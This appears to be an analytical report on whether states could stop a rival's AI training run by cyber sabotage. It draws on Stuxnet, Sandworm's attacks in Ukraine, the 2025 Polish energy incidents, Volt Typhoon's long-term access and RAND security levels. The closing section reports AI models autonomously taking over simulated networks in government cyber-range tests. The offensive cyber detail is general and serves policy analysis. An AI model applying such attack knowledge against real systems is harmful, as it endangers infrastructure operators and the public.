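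Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, estimates that Stuxnet very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. Langner calls digital weapons "dirt cheap", but he is comparing them with conventional weapons, so the two claims are compatible. Slayton doubts that cost mattered much to either government, because each valued what was at stake at around a hundred times what it spent. She also argues that attackers lose much of their advantage when they target physical equipment rather than information, and a training run involves both.

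### Centrifuges and training runs

The reasons Stuxnet took so long to prepare also apply to an AI cluster, though some apply less strongly. An attacker would still have to learn how one particular cluster works, find a way in and check that the planned effect occurs. Testing could be easier, because clusters use commercial accelerators, whereas Natanz was a secret plant whose machines nobody could buy. An exact copy would still be expensive, since 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million at 2025 prices, but a smaller one might be good enough. Langner also expects attacks on widely used standard equipment to need fewer resources than Stuxnet did, so Stuxnet's four years are not a minimum for every target.

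However, a cluster changes faster than Natanz did. Langner reckons that industrial plants adopt new control technology about ten years late, because owners want proven equipment and keep it for a long time, so weaknesses in it can last for years. A developer can build a whole data centre within months and revise its training software during a run. If a few changes to the cascades were enough to spoil the first version of Stuxnet, an attacker who studied a cluster two years ago may now know very little about it. Keeping the intelligence up to date could easily use up whatever the attacker saves on testing.

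Stuxnet's damage is less comparable to the damage from sabotaging a training run. A broken centrifuge has to be replaced, but Iran lost little because it had thousands of spares. Breaking the machines doesn't destroy a checkpoint, just as it didn't destroy the uranium Iran had already enriched, and the developer can also copy a checkpoint at almost no cost. Physical damage might hurt an AI developer more than it hurt Iran if accelerators are scarce and the violator has no reserve.

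Stuxnet's pace would not suit a training run either. Suppose a violator has 90 days of training left and the sabotage follows the schedule used at Natanz, with a month's wait and then 27 days between attacks. It would strike on days 30, 57 and 84. Small losses could accumulate for years at Natanz, but with only three attacks the saboteur would have to do much more damage each time, and the victim would be more likely to notice.

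The two sides at Natanz were also unequal. If the usual attribution is right, two of the world's most capable cyber powers attacked a country that sanctions barred from buying much of the equipment it needed. A state able to train a frontier model would probably have better engineers and better security than Iran did. Lindsay argues that the stronger side has the advantage, but that would not help an attacker whose rival is about as strong.

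Langner found that the attackers had no technical way to call Stuxnet off. The code already in the controllers would keep running whatever Washington or Tehran decided, and after August 2010 the attackers could no longer send it updates. This may have been acceptable to them, but a state that sabotages a training run to enforce an agreement would need to stop as soon as the violator complied, because a violator that expects the damage to continue has much less reason to comply.

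## How long do other state cyber operations take from first access to effect?

Most documented state cyber operations took months or years to prepare, and most of their effects lasted hours. Stuxnet was slow even by this standard, with a lead time of two to four years. A few operations were much faster. In December 2025 an intruder stopped a turbine at a Polish heat and power plant 11 days after the first trace of the intrusion in the plant's network, but customers never lost heat or electricity.

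### Nine operations and their dates

Much of the evidence comes from Ukraine. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zürich, reconstructed five operations there in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), using interviews with Ukrainian experts, leaked documents and investigators' technical reports. He attributes four of them to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russia's military intelligence service (the GRU), and thinks the GRU most likely sponsored the other.

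*Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) gives the security company Mandiant's findings on a later Sandworm operation, a power cut in October 2022. It does not give the length of the outage, but SC Media's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year* put it at less than a day.

The three remaining attacks took effect in Poland on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, describes the attacks on wind and solar farms and on a large heat and power plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* adds the attack on a smaller plant.

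| Operation | First known access | Date of effect | Lead time | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's election commission | Soon after the election was announced in March 2014 | 21 May 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Between a few hours and 20 hours |
| Power companies in western Ukraine | May 2014 | 23 December 2015 | 19 months | Up to 6 hours |
| Kyiv's power grid | Unknown; Maschmeyer counts from May 2014 | 17 December 2016 | Up to 31 months | 75 minutes |
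| NotPetya (data-destroying malware) | By May 2017, at a software supplier; development began in December 2016 | 27 June 2017 | 6 months from the start of development | Permanent loss of data |
| BadRabbit (NotPetya's successor) | Unknown; development began around September 2016 | 24 October 2017 | About 12 months from the start of development | Temporary and reversible |
| Ukrainian substations | June 2022 or earlier | 10 October 2022 | At least 3 months | Less than a day |
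| Polish wind and solar farms | 8 December 2025 or earlier | 29 December 2025 | At least 3 weeks | Remote contact lost; generation unaffected |
| Large Polish heat and power plant | March to May 2025, perhaps by a different intruder | 29 December 2025 | 7 to 10 months | Security software halted the main attack |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant | 18 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | At least 11 days | A short outage; customers unaffected |

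Sandworm worked for 19 months on the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The attack cut power to about 230,000 people, less than one per cent of the population, and the power companies restored it within six hours by switching to manual control. Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, had learned from that attack, and when it was attacked in 2016 it restored power in 75 minutes.

Most of the other victims also had a fallback. Ukraine's election commission restored its systems from backups before the vote, and the smaller Polish plant reset its controllers and reloaded saved copies of their programs. How long an effect lasted therefore depended heavily on what the victim had prepared, and an AI developer with a recent checkpoint would also have a fallback.

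NotPetya is the main exception among the effects, as it spread by itself and irreversibly destroyed data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine. Maschmeyer estimates it cut the country's 2017 economic output by about 0.5 per cent. Sandworm hid the malware in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program on 22 June and triggered it five days later, so most victims had been infected for less than a week.

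The large Polish plant is an exception in the other direction. The intruder who struck in December had gained privileged accounts and could move freely through the plant's systems, which someone had been exploring since the spring. When the intruder launched a program to wipe the plant's data, security software halted it on more than 100 machines. A second attempt that day, with a slightly altered program, also failed.

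### What the dates can hide

"First known access" means the earliest trace that investigators found, so the true date may be earlier. Mandiant never discovered how Sandworm first got into the network it attacked in 2022. In Poland, the attackers reset the devices they had used to enter the wind and solar farms, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of those devices.

The 11 days at the smaller Polish plant are also a minimum. The intruder reached the plant through a wind farm on the same private network, and nobody knows when they entered the wind farm. Once inside the plant's network, the intruder began one search at the address of its central control system, which CERT Polska takes as a sign of earlier reconnaissance.

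Other figures may be too high. Maschmeyer's figure of 31 months for the 2016 attack starts from the first emails Sandworm sent to prepare the 2015 attack, so it includes work on a different target. Counting only from the 2015 blackout gives about 12 months. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the intruder at the large Polish plant in the spring was also the attacker in December. If they were different, the attacker may have needed much less than seven months.

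The table is also missing whole operations. Staff at the smaller Polish plant first blamed the outage on a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance there. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of similar events, and the investigation then took more than three months, according to its notice of 8 August, *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Had the plant been the only target, the outage might have been recorded as a maintenance error. Covert degradation that works as intended would also look like an ordinary fault, so the table probably understates how often covert sabotage succeeds.

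It also omits operations attackers abandoned and plans they never carried out, such as Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disrupt Iran's air defences by cyber attack at the start of a larger assault. Nobody can calculate a success rate or a typical lead time from only the cases that came to light.

The nine also come from a narrow set of attackers. Investigators attribute the Ukrainian operations to Russia, and CERT Polska traces the Polish ones to a group with links to Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos blame a different group, with moderate confidence. Maschmeyer chose Ukraine partly because it should have been an easy target for Russia. The two countries have similar languages and cultures, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and much of Ukraine's industry used Russian technology. An American operation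 against a Chinese cluster, or a Chinese one against an American cluster, would have fewer of these advantages.

### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer argues that lead times are long and effects short because a cyber attacker has to work secretly inside a system that someone else designed and runs. The attacker must find a weakness, use it without being noticed, gain control of the system, and keep that control until the effect occurs. Maschmeyer calls this subversion and compares it to a spy taking a job in a factory to damage the machinery.

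He argues that improving the speed, intensity or control of such an operation tends to worsen the other two. Speed is the time from the start of the operation to its effect. Intensity combines the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control is the attacker's hold over the target system and over what the attack does there. Hackers in a hurry learn less about the target and make more mistakes, so they have less control. A larger attack touches more systems, which gives people more chances to notice it. Greater care takes time and usually means attacking fewer targets.

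An attacker can therefore maximise at most two of speed, intensity and control. An operation that is both intense and well controlled moves at what Maschmeyer calls a "glacial pace", and is mostly useless in an urgent crisis. One that is fast and well controlled will probably be too weak to matter. One that is fast and intense is likely to fail or cause unintended damage. He allows for rare exceptions when the hackers are exceptionally skilled and lucky.

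This result is awkward for anyone who wants to enforce an AI agreement by sabotage, because the attack has to take effect before the training run ends, stop a whole cluster for long enough to matter, and leave lawful projects alone.

NotPetya and BadRabbit come closest to a controlled test, because Sandworm built them from largely the same code. NotPetya took six months and spread out of control, reaching organisations in 65 countries, including the Russian state oil company Rosneft. For BadRabbit, Sandworm made the damage reversible and stopped the malware from spreading automatically. BadRabbit took 12 months, hit about 200 targets and achieved nothing that Maschmeyer could measure. Some of its longer lead time may have nothing to do with the added control, because Sandworm began BadRabbit about three months before NotPetya and then developed both at the same time.

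The attack on the election commission also fits. Ukraine called the election unexpectedly, so the hackers had about two months, and they overlooked the backups.

Sandworm spent longer on the 2016 attack on Kyiv's grid than on the 2015 attack, and built malware that could have caused lasting physical damage. But the hackers made an error in addressing the equipment, so part of the attack failed and the outage was shorter than the year before. Maschmeyer counts this as support for his theory that greater intensity reduces both speed and control. The theory is difficult to refute, because it fits slow failures as well as quick ones. Only an operation that did well on speed, intensity and control together would count against it, and none of the nine did.

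Sandworm was also lucky. The power companies it attacked in 2015 had all discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none reported it or acted on it. If one had, Sandworm could have lost more than a year's work.

The later cases give the theory moderate support. In 2022 Sandworm saved time by attempting less. Proska and colleagues point out that its 2015 and 2016 attacks combined several kinds of disruption against the power companies' control systems, whereas the 2022 attack seems only to have sent unauthorised commands to switch off substations. At the smaller Polish plant, the intruder failed to connect to some of the equipment, and CERT Polska thinks incomplete reconnaissance was the most likely reason. The attack on the wind and solar farms hit at least 30 sites within a day but had little effect at each.

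Of these cases, the trilemma explains the attack on the large Polish plant least well. The attacker seems to have had plenty of time and wide access, but security software stopped the attack. The trilemma covers the attacker's trade-offs but not the quality of the defence, which may matter more against a frontier AI developer than it did against Ukrainian power companies.

### Could preparation be shorter?

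Several scholars expect cyber operations to be fast. Maschmeyer names Lucas Kello, Richard Harknett and Max Smeets among those who think information technology speeds up the ways states compete short of war. The closest criticism of Maschmeyer's own argument is Jason Healey's *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022). Healey is a scholar at Columbia University who has twice worked on cyber policy in the White House.

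Healey accepts the trade-offs but adds a fourth quality, secrecy, which an attacker can give up to move faster. His example is a Chinese intelligence operation that broke into more than 30,000 email servers and made little effort to hide. The Russian spies behind the SolarWinds intrusion moved slowly because they took great care to avoid detection.

A state enforcing an agreement could make some use of this, since overt disruption gives up secrecy once the attack begins and the violator would probably guess who was responsible. But giving up secrecy saves time only in the last stage, because a developer that notices the intrusion before then can shut the attacker out and protect the run.

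Healey also argues that Maschmeyer pays too little attention to attacks that reach many victims through one shared weakness. The SolarWinds hack gave the attackers a way into 18,000 organisations, of which they exploited just over a hundred. He observes that the operations Maschmeyer rates as most successful, NotPetya and the Russian attack on the satellite company Viasat, were both of this type. Such an attack saves time because the attacker doesn't have to study each victim separately.

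Clusters in different countries use much of the same commercial hardware and software, so an attack on a shared component could halt lawful training runs, possibly including the attacker's own, along with the prohibited one. Enforcement usually targets one cluster, and attacking only that cluster requires the slow, specific preparation that attacks on shared components avoid.

Finally, Healey suspects that states have caused little damage because they did not want to risk more. A government that feared for its survival might accept dangers that Sandworm's commanders did not. In his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations tend to become less effective, and so less attractive, as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Stopping a secret training run that breaks a treaty would be both important and urgent. Taking more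 risk might make an attack larger, but it would not help the attacker understand an unfamiliar cluster any sooner.

The best evidence for shorter preparation is the 2022 power cut in Ukraine. Proska and colleagues think Sandworm may have developed the part of the attack aimed at the grid in as little as two months, and that Russia could probably develop similar attacks on other manufacturers' equipment quickly. The hackers saved effort by using software that was already part of the control system. They had also been attacking Ukraine's power grid for more than seven years, and no state is known to have comparable practice in disrupting AI clusters.

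### Four parts of lead time

Lead time has four parts: reconnaissance, access, tailoring and approval. Reconnaissance means learning what the target consists of and who runs it. Access means getting into the right part of it. Tailoring means working out how to produce a particular effect on that system, and testing the method where possible. Approval means getting permission from whoever has authority to order the attack. The four overlap, and a state can do some of them long before a breach.

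Tailoring an attack to its target can be the longest part of an operation, as it was in the 2015 attack. Sandworm sent its first emails to the power companies in May 2014 and needed about five months to get from their office computers to the systems that run the grid. It then spent another 14 months, about three-quarters of the total, learning to operate them.

In 2022 the phases were shorter. Sandworm was in the victim's network by June, reached the control system within about a month, and may have finished preparing its attack by 23 September. It then seems to have waited up to three weeks. On 10 October the attack cut the power as Russia began several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the same city.

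In the earlier example of a 120-day training run, 80 days remained once the other state's leaders had decided to act. Of the nine operations, only those against the election commission, the Polish wind and solar farms and the smaller Polish plant could have been completed in that time, and each did little harm. An operation like the one in 2022 would take effect too late if the attacker began without access. If the attacker were already inside the relevant system when the breach of the agreement began, two months of tailoring would leave about 20 days of the run to disrupt.

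Reconnaissance and access are the easiest parts to finish in advance. Tailoring the attack is harder, because clusters change quickly and a violator could use one that the attacker has never studied. A state that has watched its rival's declared data centres for years could still need the full lead time if the breach happens somewhere else.

### Who has to approve an attack

Incident reports contain almost nothing about approval, because investigators can see what the intruder did but not the discussions behind it. Sandworm may have waited in 2022 because it had no orders yet. Proska and colleagues suggest that the hackers were waiting for a specific moment, but lack the evidence to connect the power cut with the missile strikes.

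In the United States, the main rules are in National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which President Trump issued in August 2018. The text is classified, but it governs which agencies can launch cyber operations and how they get authorisation, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, which relays a report by the news site Nextgov/FCW. The report also listed NSPM-13 among the policies the administration would re-examine as it carried out its new cyber strategy. Any resulting changes may be classified too.

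In August 2026 Trump issued a newer memorandum, public in outline, ordering a programme of cyber operations against foreign criminal groups that attack Americans. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) describes two executive directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, with help from private companies. Those companies need express written government approval before they conduct an operation that has effects on a target, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*. Wiley sees a similarity to the review process in NSPM-13. The new memorandum does not replace that process for attacks on other states, so it would not provide a quicker way to authorise an attack on a rival's cluster.

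An attack on a cluster would probably need approval more than once. Breaking into a rival's data centre to prepare is a sensitive operation, and leaders would have to approve it months or years before they knew of any breach of the agreement. The decision to strike would come later, as part of the decision time C.

Approving the preparation early would save the most time, but it would mean hacking a treaty partner that might be complying fully. If the partner found the intrusion, it could reasonably question whether the other side had ever meant to keep the agreement. Deciding in advance who could order a strike and what standard of evidence would apply would also save time. Outsiders cannot judge how much time this would save in Washington, because no public source gives the time a decision under NSPM-13 takes.

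## Can a state keep hidden access to a rival's AI systems for years?

A state can keep hidden access to some of a rival's networks for years, and Chinese hackers have kept such access to American infrastructure for at least five years. Keeping access to an AI training cluster would be harder, because developers replace clusters and move work between them much faster than utilities change their equipment. There is no publicly known case of anyone keeping access to a frontier training cluster for that long.

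If a state already has access to a rival's systems, it doesn't have to do reconnaissance and break in after the rival breaches the agreement, but the access has to last until then. An army preparing for a war that it expects to start itself can choose when to use its access. In October 2026 Chris Butera of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that hackers affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in critical infrastructure to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing", according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*. A state enforcing an agreement needs working access at all times, because the violator chooses when the breach happens.

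Hidden access is useful only while the rival hasn't found it and still uses the systems it depends on. It must also reach the machines that carry out the prohibited training run. For example, hackers could read a developer's office email for a decade without gaining any way to stop its cluster.

### Volt Typhoon

The strongest precedent is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies say works for the Chinese state. China denies any involvement. The group entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries. The agencies saw signs that it had kept its access to some of these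 networks for at least five years.

Keeping hidden access took continuous work. The hackers studied each organisation and its staff beforehand, and returned to the same victims over several years to check that their access still worked. They stole new passwords as the old ones went out of date, in one case probably three times in four years. Otherwise they did very little, so defenders had little to notice.

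However, the five years of access were to office networks. CISA confirmed only one case in which the hackers reached a control system, a computer that operates physical equipment, and in that case they could also have reached a second. The agencies were highly confident that the group meant to use its office access to get to such systems, but nobody knows how much it could have disrupted, because no public report attributes an outage to it.

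Intruders can keep access for a long time and still achieve little. In November 2023, Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small utility in Massachusetts, discovered intruders while installing new monitoring tools. They had probably been inside since February, more than 300 days, according to ITPro's *300 days under the radar*. The utility kept its control equipment on a separate part of the network, which stopped the intruders from taking it over, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading: Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*. Dragos, the security company that investigated, links the intruders to Volt Typhoon and says the utility then changed its network layout to remove any advantage they still had. Dragos's account is a customer story for its own product, but it is entirely plausible that a redesign would shut out an intruder, and an AI developer might redesign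 its network for reasons unrelated to security.

### Removal and return

American officials first disclosed the campaign in May 2023. That December the US government took down a network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its traffic, and two months later the agencies published their advisory so that other victims could search for intruders.

Officials and companies disagree about whether Volt Typhoon kept its access to American networks. At a conference in July 2025, Kristina Walter, who directed the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, said the hackers had "really failed" to persist quietly in them, according to The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was 'not successful' at persisting in critical infrastructure*. Seven months later Rob Lee, chief executive of Dragos, said the group was still embedding itself in US infrastructure, and that there were compromised sites in the United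 States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* also reports Lee's view that some of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the group, but that water utilities probably never will.

Both speakers had an interest in the answer, since Walter's centre had helped run the response and Lee's company sells services that search for intruders. Later evidence favours Lee on whether the campaign continued. In October 2026 researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen described a second hidden network, which they call Silent Train. The group started building it before the 2023 takedown and used it more heavily afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). Lumen's monitoring led to hundreds of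 notifications to victims over three years. McLaughlin's *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (NPR, 2026) reports that the hackers took a new route to their target each time and covered their tracks.

But a notification doesn't show how long an intruder stayed, so Walter may still be right that the group lost many of its original footholds. A campaign can continue after losing footholds if the attacker has enough staff to replace them. Dragos has identified a separate team that breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon, which suggests a standing organisation with a division of labour.

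If Volt Typhoon's purpose is to slow an American military mobilisation, it may also need access to only some of several hundred organisations, and could lose access to the others. A state enforcing an AI agreement has far fewer targets, and it needs access to the particular one that breaks the rules. That target would probably be better at finding intruders than a small-town water department.

### How quickly AI infrastructure changes

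AI clusters have a much shorter life than the industrial equipment utilities rely on. Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, said in 2024 that it would release a new generation every year instead of every two. Its March 2025 roadmap scheduled new products for the second half of 2025, 2026 and 2027. Each generation brings changes to the machines around the chips and to the software that runs them, so an attacker has to relearn part of the system.

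Developers keep chips for several years. Starting in January 2025, the cloud provider Amazon assumed a useful life of five years for some of its servers, down from six, and cited the pace of AI development as a reason. But the largest runs tend to move to the newest cluster, while older chips go to smaller jobs or serve finished models to customers. An attacker could therefore keep access to an old cluster for years after the largest runs had moved elsewhere. A cluster that stays in use can also change quickly. The AI company xAI said it doubled its Colossus cluster in Memphis from 100,000 to 200,000 accelerators in 92 days.

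Runs also move between sites and suppliers. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model in 2023 across several data centres. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft for computing, but by the end of 2025 it was also buying from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, which need different software. To keep access to such a company's runs, a state would need to be inside several suppliers' systems and understand more than one kind of chip.

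An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a rival has a 20 per cent chance each year of discovering a foothold, and a 40 per cent chance each year of removing it unknowingly by replacing equipment. The probability that the foothold survives three years is

(0.8 × 0.6)³ ≈ 0.11.

Without the replacements it would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. If there is also an even chance that the violator uses a cluster the attacker has never entered, the 11 per cent chance falls to between 5 and 6 per cent. An attacker who keeps renewing access, as Volt Typhoon did, would do better, though each return gives the defenders another opportunity to notice the intrusion.

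A company may keep the same staff accounts and administrative software when it replaces a whole cluster of AI chips. Silent Train's operators concentrated on software that organisations use to manage many devices at once, and access to that software might survive changes to the equipment it manages. This would give the attacker a head start on the next cluster, but the attacker would still have to learn how to disrupt it.

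An attacker may also not know where a secret project is. Iran was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, while Stuxnet's makers were attacking Natanz, and did not tell inspectors about it until September 2009. American officials said they had been watching Fordow for years, but Stuxnet was written for Natanz, so knowing about Fordow would not have made the malware work there.

Under an AI agreement, declared data centres would be the riskiest places to cheat, but they would also be the easiest to study for years. Pre-positioned access is therefore most useful against a violator that diverts a declared cluster to a prohibited run, which is also the breach that gives the least warning.

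### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for the security of AI developers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) based on interviews with more than 30 experts. Each of the scale's five levels specifies the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacks that the system should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
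| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Operations by criminal syndicates, and theft by insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Any government that tried to stop a rival's prohibited training run would treat the operation as a top priority, and SL5 is the only security level meant to withstand such an attacker. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

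RAND's levels cover the theft of a finished model's weights and exclude sabotage, so a good score doesn't guarantee protection against sabotage. Defenders can watch for a thief moving terabytes of data out of the building or across the network, but limits on outgoing data do little to stop a saboteur, who doesn't need to take anything.

Other measures would threaten any hidden foothold. SL3 includes frequent searches for intruders, regular comparison of systems with a trusted configuration, and two independent layers of security. The number of layers rises to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and at SL5 the stored weights are kept on a network with no outside connection. If a developer isolated its training cluster in the same way, an attacker might keep a foothold for years but be unable to send it orders. Stuxnet's makers lost the ability to send orders to their malware in August 2010.

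### How secure are the laboratories now?

In 2026 the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged frontier AI companies' security broadly equivalent to SL3, a security level that is not designed to stop a state. Its evidence includes a 2023 breach in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Neither incident involved access to a training cluster.

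Hendrycks regards laboratory security as lax, and the companies' own plans partly support this view. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security ranging from about SL2 to about SL4, and reserved the highest level for AI that could fully automate AI research. A company that followed this plan would reach SL4 at about the time an intelligence recursion became possible, and a rival might have had years to get into its systems by then.

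Yet AI developers have tightened security. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls protecting its model weights, mainly against attackers without a state's resources. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see sensitive projects, moved some of its technology onto offline computers and blocked outgoing connections by default. AI tools that find software flaws in bulk may also help developers close some of the routes intruders use.

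Hendrycks may be right that a determined state can still get into these companies but wrong to infer that it could stay. Security improvements meant to stop criminals can accidentally expose or cut off a state's existing access, as happened at Littleton. Some supporters of MAIM want governments to deliberately leave data centres unhardened, but a company worried about theft has reason to refuse.

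All this evidence concerns American companies, so it is mainly relevant to a Chinese operation against an American cluster. It is weak evidence of how long American access to a Chinese laboratory would last, though the United States has prepared footholds abroad. RAND cites a 2013 Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants, some of which were physical devices.

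The lack of a public case of hidden access to an AI cluster is weak evidence that none exists. According to RAND, most advanced hacking groups persist for years before being discovered, and national security experts said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. In August 2026, US officials disclosed that QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group active since 2018, had broken into three Department of Energy national laboratories in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. Some of the department's laboratories run the country's most powerful supercomputers, but nothing in that report suggests the group reached one.

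### Losing access by using it

Once an attack halts a cluster, the victim has a strong reason to search its systems and close the way in. The attacker can also lose access to other systems, because defenders share what they learn. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said exposure forced Volt Typhoon to give up methods it had used to breach infrastructure, according to The Record. A state that used its best methods to stop one training run might lose access to military networks it had entered the same way. Its intelligence agencies could reasonably object, particularly if they expected the run to resume within weeks.

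The attacker would also lose a source of information. The access a state uses to disrupt a run may be how it learned that the agreement had been breached, and after an overt attack it could no longer watch whether the violator was starting again. Volt Typhoon's return shows that a persistent group can rebuild its access. But a state that struck on day 40 of a 120-day run would have only 80 days to get back in and attack again, and the violator's engineers would now expect it.

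Covert degradation would preserve access for longer, at the cost of a quick effect.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

A victim that discovers an intruder in its systems usually cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) describes this problem, building on an older idea in international relations called the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself and frightens its neighbours into arming too. With conventional forces, states can sometimes reassure each other by investing in plainly defensive measures, such as fortifications.

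Buchanan argues that hacking makes a rival's intentions hard to judge. A state that wants to be able to attack quickly has to break in early, but so does a state that only wants warning of what a rival is planning. The two kinds of intrusion look alike, and an intruder who came to read files may later be able to destroy them. A cautious victim therefore assumes the worst and breaks into more of its rival's networks, which alarms the rival in turn.

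Volt Typhoon is a partial exception. CISA and its partners concluded that the group was preparing for disruption because its targets and behaviour did not fit traditional espionage. Small water utilities hold few secrets worth stealing, and the hackers took little except the information they needed to keep their access. Spying was the natural explanation when another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, entered telecommunications companies, which carry other people's communications. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, reported in September 2026 that the CIA's deputy director still considered Salt Typhoon a problem.

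US agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage partly because its choice of targets didn't fit ordinary espionage. That reasoning would fail at an AI laboratory, which has many secrets worth stealing. A laboratory that discovered hidden access might assume it was for ordinary espionage and respond mildly, which would suit the intruder. During a dispute over compliance, the same discovery could look like the first stage of an attack. If the agreement provided for inspections, the intruder would find it harder to excuse hidden access as a way of checking compliance, at least in declared facilities.

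The risk of discovery also puts pressure on the state holding the access. If that state sees the rival starting to search its own systems, it may have only days to use the access before losing it, possibly while the evidence that the rival broke the agreement is still in doubt. A government that had planned to deliberate for ten days might then strike early, or lose the access it had spent years maintaining.

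## Do AI hacking tools remove the need for long preparation?

AI hacking tools shorten some of the preparation for a cyberattack but do not remove it. In government tests during 2026, AI models took control of whole simulated company networks without human help, sometimes in less than a day. There is much less evidence that AI can work out how to produce a chosen effect on an unfamiliar system. Faster tools also don't shorten the time leaders need to approve an attack. Defenders have these tools too, and may use them to find a foothold that an attacker has kept for years.

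CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) says that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, and gives this as one reason cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Skilled people are also scarce, and Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* notes that Russian cyber operations became cruder within weeks of the invasion. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself, could do much of this labour, and a state could run many copies at once. But labour is only part of the lead time. Stuxnet's makers also had to wait for people to carry the malware into Natanz, and Sandworm may have waited up to three weeks for an order.

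### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and tests whether AI models can take them over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

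If a person can finish the simulation in 20 hours, it must leave out most of what takes real attackers months. AISI gave Mythos Preview network access at the start, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. For these reasons, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Results improved quickly. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range with stronger security and no attack route planted by the designers.

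| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
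| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a fault cut short a twelfth) |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. A government could easily afford thousands of such attempts and could spend more on each. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance kept rising with the amount of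 computation a model could use.

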